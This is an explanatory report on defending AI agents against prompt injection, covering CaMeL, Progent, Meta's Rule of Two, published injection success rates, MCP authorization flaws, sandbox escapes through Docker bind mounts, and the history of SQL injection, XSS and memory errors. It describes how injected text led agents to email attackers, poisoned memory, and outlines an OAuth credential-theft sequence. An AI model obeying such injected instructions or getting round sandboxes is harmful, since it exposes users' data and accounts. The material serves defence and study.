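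Other designs enforce narrower rules. Microsoft's FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how secret it is, then checks the labels before a tool runs. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls and arguments, and developers can add it without rewriting the agent. In the Progent paper's own tests, it cut the success rate of injections on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. Each ran CaMeL separately. The database contained an injected instruction, which the first two agents safely handled as data. The coordinating agent then put a summary containing the instruction into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging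 agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added a step to email the attacker.

The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark for groups of agents, injections succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Injections can therefore still get through when each agent has CaMeL, but the fixed attacks in the benchmark rarely did. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the loss was modest with the most capable models.

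Narisetty and colleagues warn that designs of this kind have mostly earned their near-zero rates on fixed benchmarks, which also made the earlier defences look stronger than they were. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent with a weak open model. Progent cut the average success of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to get around it did no better, at 2.6 per cent. This is weak evidence because the test used only one handwritten attack template. *AutoDojo* also found that some defences of this type kept working when the attacks adapted. There is good reason to expect this, because rewording an attack doesn't change a fixed rule about recipients, so the attacker has to do damage using only the actions that the rule allows.

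### The Rule of Two

Most developers won't build a new interpreter, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers them something simpler. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
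- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, except that the third property also covers changes such as deleting files.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. The assistant has all three properties, so a spam message could make it forward private mail. A developer can drop A by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders, drop B by running it in a test environment without real data, or restrict C by allowing new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. For most people, only restricting C leaves the assistant useful.

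That relies heavily on the person approving the draft, and Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Meta also says the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms such as misinformation in the agent's reply.

Stored memory makes the rule harder to apply. Meta counts the properties within a session, which begins with a fresh context, but MemGhost's false notes carried over from one conversation to the next. A developer who splits a task into two safe sessions therefore has to treat anything saved in the first as untrustworthy input to the second.

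### Current success rates

An injection success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards.

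Newer models have lower published rates. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, that its agents' safety improved most in resistance to injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two of the results. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol is second-hand, from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

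Independent results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's injection figures.

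| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios | The Decoder gives no number | 0% of attacks succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test, July 2026 | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of injection from outside content | Cross gives no number | 97.13% "robustness" |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 | 15 | 2.3% |
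| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 | 15 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 | 15 | 94.3% |

Only the last three rows can be compared fairly, and the gap between them is very large. A developer's choice of model can matter more than any filter. Kimi and Nemotron are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but whoever runs one must also supply the safeguards. The Opus 5 result in the second row came from the same company and the same number of attempts as the tracker results, but the tests may have used different attacks. The Decoder's figures are evidence of progress between Anthropic's own models, since the previous one, Opus 4.8, scored 5.5 per cent on the same test.

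Results change when the attacker is stronger. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used sixteen AI agents as the attacker. The agents worked in teams of two, shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Together they had 320 tries at each of 100 invented scenarios.

The Google DeepMind researchers made the goal of each attack a harmless but irrelevant tool call. For example, one attack had to get an agent booking a tutoring session to record the user's blood pressure. The researchers wanted to know whether a model obeys outside text at all, and a harmful goal would also have tested whether the model recognises harm. They also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini.

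When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. When they ran on Argon itself, they broke it in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 per cent within the full 320. They broke three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 99 per cent of scenarios. These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve against a finished product, because the tests used harmless goals and left out defences. But both attackers faced the same Argon model, so a developer's test result can go out of date when a better attacking model appears, even if the developer's own model has not changed.

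### What repetition does to a small rate

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Cutting the success rate to 0.1 per cent lowers that chance to about 10 per cent, but making 1,000 attempts raises it back to about 63 per cent.

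Real prompt injection attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which one attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 per cent and a hundred attempts 63 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. Nearly all attempts probably fail in some situations, while in others one succeeds early, so extrapolating from an average rate can exaggerate the danger.

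An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect, because later tries become more likely to succeed. In the swarm test, the success rate was 13 per cent after 150 tries and 34 per cent after 320. If every try had had the same independent chance, the second figure would have been about 26 per cent. With only 100 scenarios, the difference is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect from agents that share notes.

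A published rate may also be the share of attacks that succeed, which is lower than the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeds. Anthropic reported that 1.4 per cent of attacks worked against Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, with the attacker allowed 100 attempts in each environment. The share of environments with at least one successful attack could be much higher.

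Some attackers don't need to target the same user more than once. If an attacker sends one email to each of 10,000 users, and each email has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the attack will produce 100 victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### When a low rate is good enough

One view of these figures is that attack success rates have fallen far enough to make some uses acceptable, as with other software that is never perfectly secure. Another is that any rate above zero is unsafe, because an adaptive attacker will eventually find whatever weakness remains. Narisetty and colleagues lean towards the second view, writing that a defence whose chance of failure climbs with repetition "reduces incidents; it does not bound them." PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1 per cent rate as "meaningful risk".

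The first position is right for agents that can't do much damage. If an agent reads public web pages in a browser with no saved logins, a successful injection may produce a bad summary, and the user can try again. The same goes for a coding agent that works in an isolated copy of a project without passwords, provided someone reviews its changes. Lower attack success rates also help against attackers who send the same message to everyone. Anthropic's improved browser safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4 per cent, from 8.0 per cent for the model alone, which would spare about five of every six victims.

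The second is right for an agent that reads messages from strangers, can see private data or money, and can send either away without a check. Anyone can write to it as often as they like, and one success may be impossible to undo. Attackers can succeed even if they can't see how the agent responds. MemGhost's attacker practised on an imitation and then needed only one email. The developer should assume that an injection will eventually work, and either take away one of the agent's three abilities or require a person to approve each payment and each message to a new recipient.

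## Defences built into the platform

Developers can restrict an agent only after they realise it needs restricting. Platform maintainers can take over part of that work, and they tend to do so in stages. They first advise developers to take care, then add an optional protective setting, later turn it on by default, and eventually make it mandatory.

MCP's Python software kit made protection against DNS rebinding a default in December 2025. Previously, the kit left servers on a user's own machine open to this attack unless the developer configured the protection, according to Vulners' *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Python SDK does not enable DNS rebinding protection*. Version 1.23.0 supplies the protection automatically, according to a record republished by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's incident response centre. Developers who build a server from the kit's lower-level parts still have to configure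 it themselves.

An MCP server can interrupt a task to ask the user something, such as whether to delete three files. Earlier versions of the protocol recommended that servers do this only while handling a request from the user's application. Model Context Protocol (2026) made this restriction compulsory in the July 2026 revision. By contrast, Anthropic gave only advice in the dispute with OX Security over how MCP starts local servers.

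### How MCP's authorization rules changed

MCP's authorization rules use OAuth, which lets an application reach a server without learning the user's password. The user logs in at a separate service and approves the application's access. The service sends the application a short-lived code through the browser. The application exchanges the code for a token, which it includes in each request to the server.

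*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists what each version of the protocol changed. The launch version is dated 5 November 2024, about three weeks before Anthropic announced MCP.

| Version | What it added | Problem it addressed | What stayed optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization rules | None | Everything |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth | No common way to log in | Using the framework at all |
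| 18 June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for | Hostile servers obtaining tokens meant for other services | Login itself |
| 25 November 2025 | A published identity document for each client, as the recommended method | Self-registered clients can claim any name | The document, since self-registration remained available |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check which login service answered, and tie stored credentials to it | Clients confusing one login service with another | Login services may still leave out their name |

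To limit the misuse of stolen tokens, the June 2025 rule requires a client to say which server it wants a token for, so that every other server can refuse it. Without this restriction, a hostile MCP server could take the token a client gave it and use it to read a company's mail, if the company's mail server accepted tokens from the same login service.

The July 2026 rule is meant to prevent mix-up attacks, which are possible because one MCP client deals with many login services. A hostile server causes the client to treat the attacker's login service as the one in use, while the user is actually logging in to a legitimate one. The client then sends the legitimate service's code to the attacker. Under the rule, the client compares the issuer, which is the name in the login service's response, with the name of the service it has on record for that login. This works only if the legitimate service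 includes its name. The maintainers say a future version will require clients to reject responses without a name, so for now clients can accept them.

Few rules can be tied to a particular flaw, because the release notes mostly describe types of attack. The issuer rule has the clearest history. In early 2026 the researcher who publishes as felixbillieres reported an attack of this kind to Anthropic, which confirmed the attack was viable but closed the report as a duplicate. The project was already tracking the problem in a public request to make the issuer check mandatory.

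MCP still requires no authentication by default, as Kale (2026) wrote in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* after the fifth version appeared. The July revision deprecated self-registration but kept it for compatibility with login services that don't support the newer method, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*. The project has also promised to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, which gives developers time to adapt but keeps weaker methods in use.

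Even a compulsory rule protects users only if software follows it. GCVE's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026), published nine months after the June 2025 rule, describes a login component that ignored the client's choice of server and issued tokens for a more general address. In October 2026, sixteen months after the rule, the maintainers of MCP's own TypeScript kit disclosed that servers built with it accepted tokens meant for another service, as KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports.

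The project has since tied its rules more closely to code. In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced tiers for the official kits, with requirements for features and maintenance. Since July 2026, a proposed change to the standard can't become final until it has a matching test, and the project uses the same tests to grade the kits. The tests should catch a kit that omits a rule, but they won't catch subtle mistakes they don't cover, and independent developers don't have to run them.

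### Protective code as a new target

The code that implements a new authorization rule can have flaws of its own. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) describes how an attacker could make Cloudflare's login library skip the check for PKCE, a one-time proof key that stops a thief from using a stolen authorization code. The advisory appeared on 1 May 2025, five weeks after MCP adopted OAuth.

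Other flaws came from fitting MCP to companies' existing login systems. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes remote servers that acted as a login service for MCP clients and as a client of the company's existing login service. Some didn't tie each login attempt to the browser session that started it, so an attacker could send a user a malicious link, receive the resulting code and take over the account. Obsidian reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and vendors fixed them in late September.

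To find out where to log in, a client also has to fetch web addresses chosen by an MCP server, which can expose it to SSRF. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springaicommunity/Mcp-Client-Security package* reports that a Java security library fetched such addresses without the SSRF checks that MCP's security specification requires.

The Python kit had a more serious flaw in the same step. Its maintainers published an advisory in September 2026, which The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) summarises. The attacker needed to run an MCP server that the victim's application would connect to. The attack then had four steps:

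1. The application asked the hostile server which login service to use.
2. The server named the attacker's own login service. Alternatively, it supplied details that named the real service but gave the attacker's address as the place to exchange codes for tokens.
3. The kit did not always check the answer. It sent that address the authorization code, the proof key and the client secret, which is the application's own long-lived password at the login service.
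4. The attacker presented these at the real login service and received a token with whatever permissions the application had.

The security company Cycode, which reported the flaw, carried out the whole exchange in a test. PKCE did not prevent the attack, because the application sent the attacker the proof key along with the code. When a person had to log in, the page they approved was genuine. Applications that log in unattended were easier to attack, so the maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 for those and 6.5 for applications that need a person to log in.

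Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0*, part of the vendor's 31 July 2026 comparison of MCP clients, lists that SDK version as the only client that checked the issuer. But version 2.0.0 was still vulnerable to this attack. When the hostile server named the real login service, the user logged in there and the response carried the expected issuer name. The issuer check would have passed, and the SDK would still have sent the code to the wrong address.

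Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, released on 7 September, determine which login service to expect before fetching any details, and reject details that name another. But the fix is still optional for the applications most exposed to the attack, which are unattended applications that use either of two login methods. For those methods, the maintainers warn that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". The developer has to name the login service, presumably because the kit has no other reliable way of knowing where the credentials belong. Version 1.30.0 gives a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default.

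The TypeScript kit has a similar problem. KIberblick reports that the kit's maintainers disclosed five flaws on 20 October, and that to fix three of them, developers need to change their own code or settings as well as install an update. One of the three could send one client's responses to another client.

Authorization is worth adding despite these flaws. To exploit the Python flaw, an attacker had to get an application to connect to a hostile server, whereas anyone who finds a server without a login can use it. But maintainers should expect a new round of advisories after each security feature, and these may reflect new protection more than declining quality.

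### Sandboxes

Authorization controls who may use a tool, while a sandbox limits the damage when the tool runs something harmful. OpenClaw's sandbox uses Docker, the most common software for running containers. A container is a group of programs that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine, with its own view of the files and the network.

OpenClaw used to pass the container's settings to Docker without checking them. One of these settings, a bind mount, gives the container access to a file or folder on the host machine. OpenClaw would accept a bind mount even for Docker's control socket, the file programs use to send Docker commands. An agent with access to the socket could start a new container with access to the host's entire disk. Other settings put the container on the host's network or turned off the kernel's extra restrictions. An attacker could change these settings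 through a malicious plugin, an altered configuration file or an agent that could edit its own configuration.

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults. The maintainers' fix added 691 lines and removed 6, which suggests they were mostly adding a missing check rather than correcting faulty code. A new 208-line module checks every bind mount against a list of forbidden locations, including the socket and the main system folders, and also rejects any parent folder that contains one. The list leaves out ordinary home folders, presumably because agents need to work in them, so an owner can still expose private files by mistake.

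Besides the problem with bind mounts, one flaw let anyone who could reach the machine over the network view and control the sandbox's screen without a password. Of the 39 container flaws reported by April 2026, 16 were rated high or critical.

Even a well-configured container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw may let a program escape. Two common methods strengthen the isolation. A userspace kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel and handles most of the sandboxed program's requests itself. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

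In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products with their default settings on the same Linux machine. They ran a fixed workload and counted how many different system calls (requests to the host's kernel) each product made. They then checked how many of 14 kernel features associated with past break-outs were reachable. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Product | Type of isolation | Different system calls | Risky features reachable, out of 14 |
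|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 41 | 5 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 7 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 |

The microVMs made the fewest kinds of system call, as their design suggests. The other column depends much more on the product than on the type of isolation. Arrakis did worst partly because programs inside it could reach Linux's virtualisation interface, while E2B filters its system calls strictly. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and the researchers did not replay known attacks. They decline to combine their measurements into one ranking because users face different threats. For running agent-written code, the results support choosing a microVM or userspace kernel over a plain container, and checking how the particular product is configured.

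A sandbox cannot stop an agent from misusing access that its user properly gave it. Even in the strongest virtual machine, an agent needs a token to send email, and injected text can make it send the wrong email. The sandbox allows this because it looks like an ordinary request to a permitted service, and the damage happens in the user's accounts rather than on the machine. Approval prompts, narrower credentials and the defences that restrict a deceived model's plan address this problem.

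### Approval prompts and narrower credentials

An approval prompt blocks an action until the user agrees to it, so it works only if the user reads it. There is little evidence on how often users approve prompts they haven't read. The accounts already mentioned, of OpenClaw and Claude Desktop users who approve actions in advance, don't measure how common that is, and they cover only people who stopped the prompts from appearing.

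Most requests are for things the user wants, so a high approval rate wouldn't prove carelessness. A better experiment would mix a few harmful requests into a normal week's work and count how many of the harmful ones were approved.

Some attacks leave even a careful reader with nothing to notice. In the Python attack, for example, the login page was genuine. Other attacks avoid the prompt altogether. The gateway attack on OpenClaw rewrote the list of approved commands, so it needed nobody's consent. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend requiring a separate, more trusted route for changing the list than for running a command.

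Login consent pages can also show users what they are granting and let them limit it. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* tells developers to show the client's name, the permissions it wants and the host that will receive the tokens. In its sample page, the user can untick individual permissions. This narrows the credential itself, so the limit still applies even if the user never reads another prompt.

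A platform can limit what a credential permits, where it works and how long it lasts. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with few permissions even for MCP traffic inside the company, and that its guidance warns against "full mailbox access where read-only would do". A read-only token would stop a prompt-injected agent from deleting mail, but not from reading it and sending it out through another tool.

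Narrow credentials are also less convenient for the user. In the GitHub demonstration of May 2025, a token limited to the public game would have kept the private projects private. But the user would have needed a second token for private work and had to keep the two out of the same conversation. Platforms could do more of this automatically by choosing a token to suit each task.

### Labelling where a message came from

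OpenClaw lets one agent send messages to another. Model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages as if the user had written them. The receiving agent could not distinguish them from its owner's instructions. An attacker who misled one agent, perhaps through a poisoned web page, could therefore instruct every other agent it was allowed to contact.

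The maintainers kept the user role because changing it could have broken compatibility with the providers. Instead, they gave each message a separate label recording whether it came from an outside user, another agent's session or OpenClaw itself. When OpenClaw rebuilds a conversation for the model, it puts a short note in front of any message from another session. The code that prepares long-term memory skips those messages, so they can't later appear in memory as the user's words.

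The note is a hint that a model can ignore, but the memory rule is ordinary code and applies whatever the model does. Neither part of the fix traces the message to its original source. If an agent passes on an instruction from its owner and another from a stranger's web page, both count as messages from another session.

### Checkable signs of maturity

An outsider can judge how far a platform's defences have developed by checking whether its defaults are secure, how many deployments use them, how quickly fixes spread, and whether whole classes of flaw have disappeared.

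The best data is on **secure defaults**, because anyone can read the code. Zuplo read the code of MCP clients to compare them. Its *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* describes the older line of the Python SDK, which did not check issuers. Most libraries depended on that line at the end of July 2026, but the new version had only just come out, so this is weak evidence of how fast developers will move to it. As with the Python flaw, a feature can be present and still leave an attack open.

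The share of deployments that use secure settings matters more to users, but the data are poor. Padilla counted servers that require no credentials only once, and the set of servers changes within days. Kale cites a count of 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April, but that count doesn't show how many require a login. Internet scans also miss servers on private networks and users' own machines. Repeating the same scan every few months would at least show a trend for public servers.

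**Time to update** varied widely among the sandbox products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied. They found that the developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a newer version. E2B's self-hosted edition had gone 399 days without changing its default version, and outsiders can't tell which version its cloud service runs. These figures measure only how long products took to include an update, and customers may take longer to install it. Installing an update isn't enough to fix the Python and TypeScript flaws that also need a change of settings, so counting installations would overstate how many users are protected.

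Removing a whole class of vulnerability is the strongest sign of maturity, and MCP is a partial example. Older versions of the protocol gave each connection a session ID. According to OSV, a flaw in the Python SDK let someone who obtained another user's session ID use that session while logged in as themselves, but servers without sessions were unaffected. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that follows it and keeps none of the old code can't have this flaw.

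Many servers still need to remember information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They now give the model an identifier, called a handle, to pass back on the next call. Kale warns that an attacker could use injected text to reveal a handle or plant one, and that the server must check on every request whether the caller may use it. If developers forget that check, the session flaw will return in their own code. The July revision also lets servers display interactive web pages inside an AI application. Kale expects this to lead to stored cross-site scripting, an old web flaw in which an attacker saves a script that later runs when another user views the page.

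## How SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory errors were reduced

Kale expects cross-site scripting in MCP's new interactive pages. Like SQL injection and memory errors, it has a long enough history to show how a type of flaw becomes less common. Programmers spent years patching individual flaws of all three types before they changed the tools and languages that kept producing them.

### SQL injection

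SQL is the language most programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a library's website lets readers search for books by author. The easiest way to write the search is to join the reader's text to a ready-made command, so a search for Austen sends this to the database:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'
```

The search breaks when a reader types O'Brien:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'
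```

In SQL, an apostrophe ends a piece of text. If a reader searches for the author O'Brien and the site puts the name directly into its SQL command, the database takes "O" as the author, reads "Brien" as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker could instead follow the apostrophe with valid SQL, and so read or change the whole database.

Most histories of SQL injection begin with *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article by Rain Forest Puppy that the hacker magazine *Phrack* published on Christmas Day 1998. In May 1999, in *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, Astley and Rain Forest Puppy blamed programs that failed to "quote correctly the meta characters" in their data, meaning characters such as the apostrophe that have a special role in SQL. One of Microsoft's database engines could also run Windows commands from inside a query. Because Microsoft's web server ran its queries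 with full system rights, they warned that an attacker could take over the machine.

Aithal (1999) replied to the advisory with a home-made function that replaced troublesome characters with numeric codes, calling it "not elegant, but it does work". Such a function protects a query only if the programmer remembers to call it, and only against the characters its author thought of.

A **parameterised query** removes the cause. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it and supplies the reader's text separately:

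```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
value: O'Brien
```

The database determines what the command does from the first line alone, so it can only compare the value with the names in the author column, whatever characters the value contains. Developers don't have to list the dangerous characters, and the search for O'Brien now works.

This remedy is older than the *Phrack* article, since Java's standard database interface already offered it in 1997. Yet SQL injection attacks peaked only around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). By then, many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. He says a decade of data leaks led to better defaults and that the flaw is now rare in websites.

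He gives no counts, and "rare" may be too strong for software as a whole. SQL injection ranked third on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, which is based on how often each weakness appears in recent CVE records and how severe it is. The flaw could be rare on well-maintained sites but still common in the many small or old programs that also receive CVEs.

Ignorance explains some of this persistence. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, Litchfield blamed it for how common the flaw was in the early years. A query built by joining text also passes every ordinary test, so nothing prompts the programmer to learn about placeholders. Even a programmer who knows about them may go back to joining text, because a placeholder can stand only for a value. If the library lets readers choose which column to sort by, the column's name has to go into the command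 itself. The safe solution is to choose the name from a fixed list, but the programmer has to know that this case needs different handling.

### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting is a similar confusion in the browser. A web page mixes text with HTML, the code that tells the browser how to display it, and may contain scripts, which the browser runs. If a visitor's comment contains a script and the site copies the comment into a page unchanged, the script runs in the browser of everyone who reads it. The script can do whatever those readers can do on the site. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles security incidents, issued the first widely read warning about these attacks in February 2000.

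Many sites responded by filtering, which means removing dangerous pieces from visitors' text. This was very hard because browsers accept many spellings of the same instruction and try to repair badly written pages instead of rejecting them. In October 2005 Samy Kamkar exploited this on MySpace, then one of the largest social networks. MySpace removed the word "javascript" from profiles, so he split the word across two lines, and some browsers rejoined it. His script added him as a friend of anyone who viewed an infected profile and copied itself to the viewer's profile. It spread to more than a million profiles in about 20 hours. Twenty years later OpenClaw's command allowlist had the same weakness, because its check interpreted a split line differently from the shell.

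**Escaping** converts each character that has a special meaning in HTML into a code that makes the browser display the character. For example, `<`, which normally opens an HTML tag, becomes `&lt;`. A script in a comment then appears on the page as harmless text, and a comment such as "3 < 5" also displays correctly, so the site doesn't need to recognise which comments are attacks.

At first programmers had to request escaping each time they put a value into a page, and forgetting once was enough to create a flaw. Web frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build sites, later made escaping the default. Django did so in 2008 and Ruby on Rails in 2010. Programmers now have to request raw HTML explicitly. In React, which Facebook released in 2013, the option is called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which is hard to overlook when reviewing code.

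Automatic escaping leaves some gaps. Text that is safe in the body of a page may be unsafe inside a link's address or a script, where different escaping rules apply. A site that lets visitors format their comments has to accept some HTML, so it still needs a filter. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) claims "remarkable success" for this general approach against cross-site scripting but gives no figures. The approach probably works well in companies that enforce it on all their code, but it has not come close to removing the flaw from software in general. Cross-site scripting was first on MITRE's 2024 list.

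### Memory errors and the mitigations

Programs written in C or C++ manage their own memory. Such a program might reserve space for a 16-character name and then copy in a name of 20 characters. Unless the programmer wrote a check, the last four characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. A related error is to keep using memory after releasing it for other purposes. Either error may let an attacker change data that controls what the program does next.

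James Anderson described the danger of buffer overflows in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. In 1988 the Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet. In 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 300,000 computers through overflows in Microsoft's web server, according to eWeek.

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent all staff a memo titled "Trustworthy computing" on 15 January 2002, reprinted in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that when choosing between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He wanted products to be secure as delivered and customers to receive fixes automatically. The Register mocked his example of progress, a change that stopped Outlook from spreading email viruses, because Microsoft had taken years to make it. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002)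 replied that Microsoft would have to earn trust.

Microsoft acted on the memo. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a lecture slide that cites *The New York Times*, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training. The company also drew up the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security requirements for its developers. According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the lifecycle began with Windows, and other teams often complained that it was too centred on Windows, so the company adapted it for all of them.

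Training and review reduce the number of memory errors, but C still allowed programmers to make them. The industry therefore also built mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit but do not remove it. *Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) explains how attackers got past the three most widely used mitigations.

| Mitigation | How it works | How attackers got past it |
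|---|---|---|
| Stack cookies | The program places a secret value in front of the address it will return to, and stops if an overflow has changed the value | Write to a chosen location directly, without disturbing the cookie |
| Non-executable data | The processor refuses to run code from areas meant for data | Chain together fragments of code that the program already contains |
| Address randomisation | The system moves code and data to unpredictable places | Use a memory error to leak an address, then work out where the rest is |

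Each mitigation blocked a common technique, and attackers found another. By 2012 they were routinely combining techniques. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both non-executable data and address randomisation. In five of the six, the victim's program ran a script supplied by the attacker, which could read a leaked memory address and finish building the attack while the program was running. Competitors at two hacking contests in 2012 broke into Chrome four times, although it was one of the most secure browsers.

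Stronger protection existed, but it slowed programs too much to be widely used. SoftBound detected every access outside the proper bounds, but made programs 67 per cent slower on average. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences that slowed programs by more than about 10 per cent rarely came into wide use. In 2024, Google still gave 70 per cent as the usual share of vulnerabilities that came from memory errors. The steady share shows that memory errors had not declined relative to other kinds of vulnerability, though their number may have changed.

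### How Android's share fell

Around 2019, Android's developers began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors. Android already used Java and Kotlin for many purposes, but its low-level parts needed the speed and control of C++. Rust offers both, and its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory.

Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) states that the goal was to shift new development to memory-safe languages, rather than rewrite existing code. By that release, Rust made up about 21 per cent of new low-level code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's own developers added slightly more Rust than C++ in 2025.

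Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. In 2025, the latest year for which Google has published a share, they fell below 20 per cent for the first time. The number of memory errors fell as well as their share. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 published by September. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that other kinds of flaws, which Rust did not prevent, rose from about 70 to about 114 a year as the system grew.

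Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so it may seem odd that memory errors had fallen by more than 80 per cent. Google explains this by the age of the code. If the average vulnerability survives for λ years, the share still present after t years is:

e^(−t/λ)

If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, of its original vulnerabilities, which is 7.4 times fewer than when it was new. A wider study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which imply 3.4 times fewer after five years. Old code therefore contributes fewer vulnerabilities each year, and a project that stops adding memory-unsafe code can eliminate most of its memory errors without rewriting what it already has. In Google's simulation, memory errors fell substantially even though the amount of memory-unsafe code was still growing.

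This decay depends on people finding and fixing each flaw. The estimates count only flaws that people eventually found, and better search tools can uncover old ones that everybody had missed. In November 2026 Google released fixes for 216 Android flaws. The most serious was a buffer overflow in the code that makes preview images, in a file with a copyright date of 2017. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) notes that nobody has established when the flaw entered that file. It also reports that 43.6 per cent of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix.

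Vander Stoep also compares the rate of memory-safety flaws in Rust with the rate in C and C++. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety flaw, which Google caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. He calls this a reduction of more than a thousandfold. The precise ratio is unreliable because the Rust figure rests on a single flaw and researchers have had far longer to search the older code, but neither problem could plausibly account for a gap this large.

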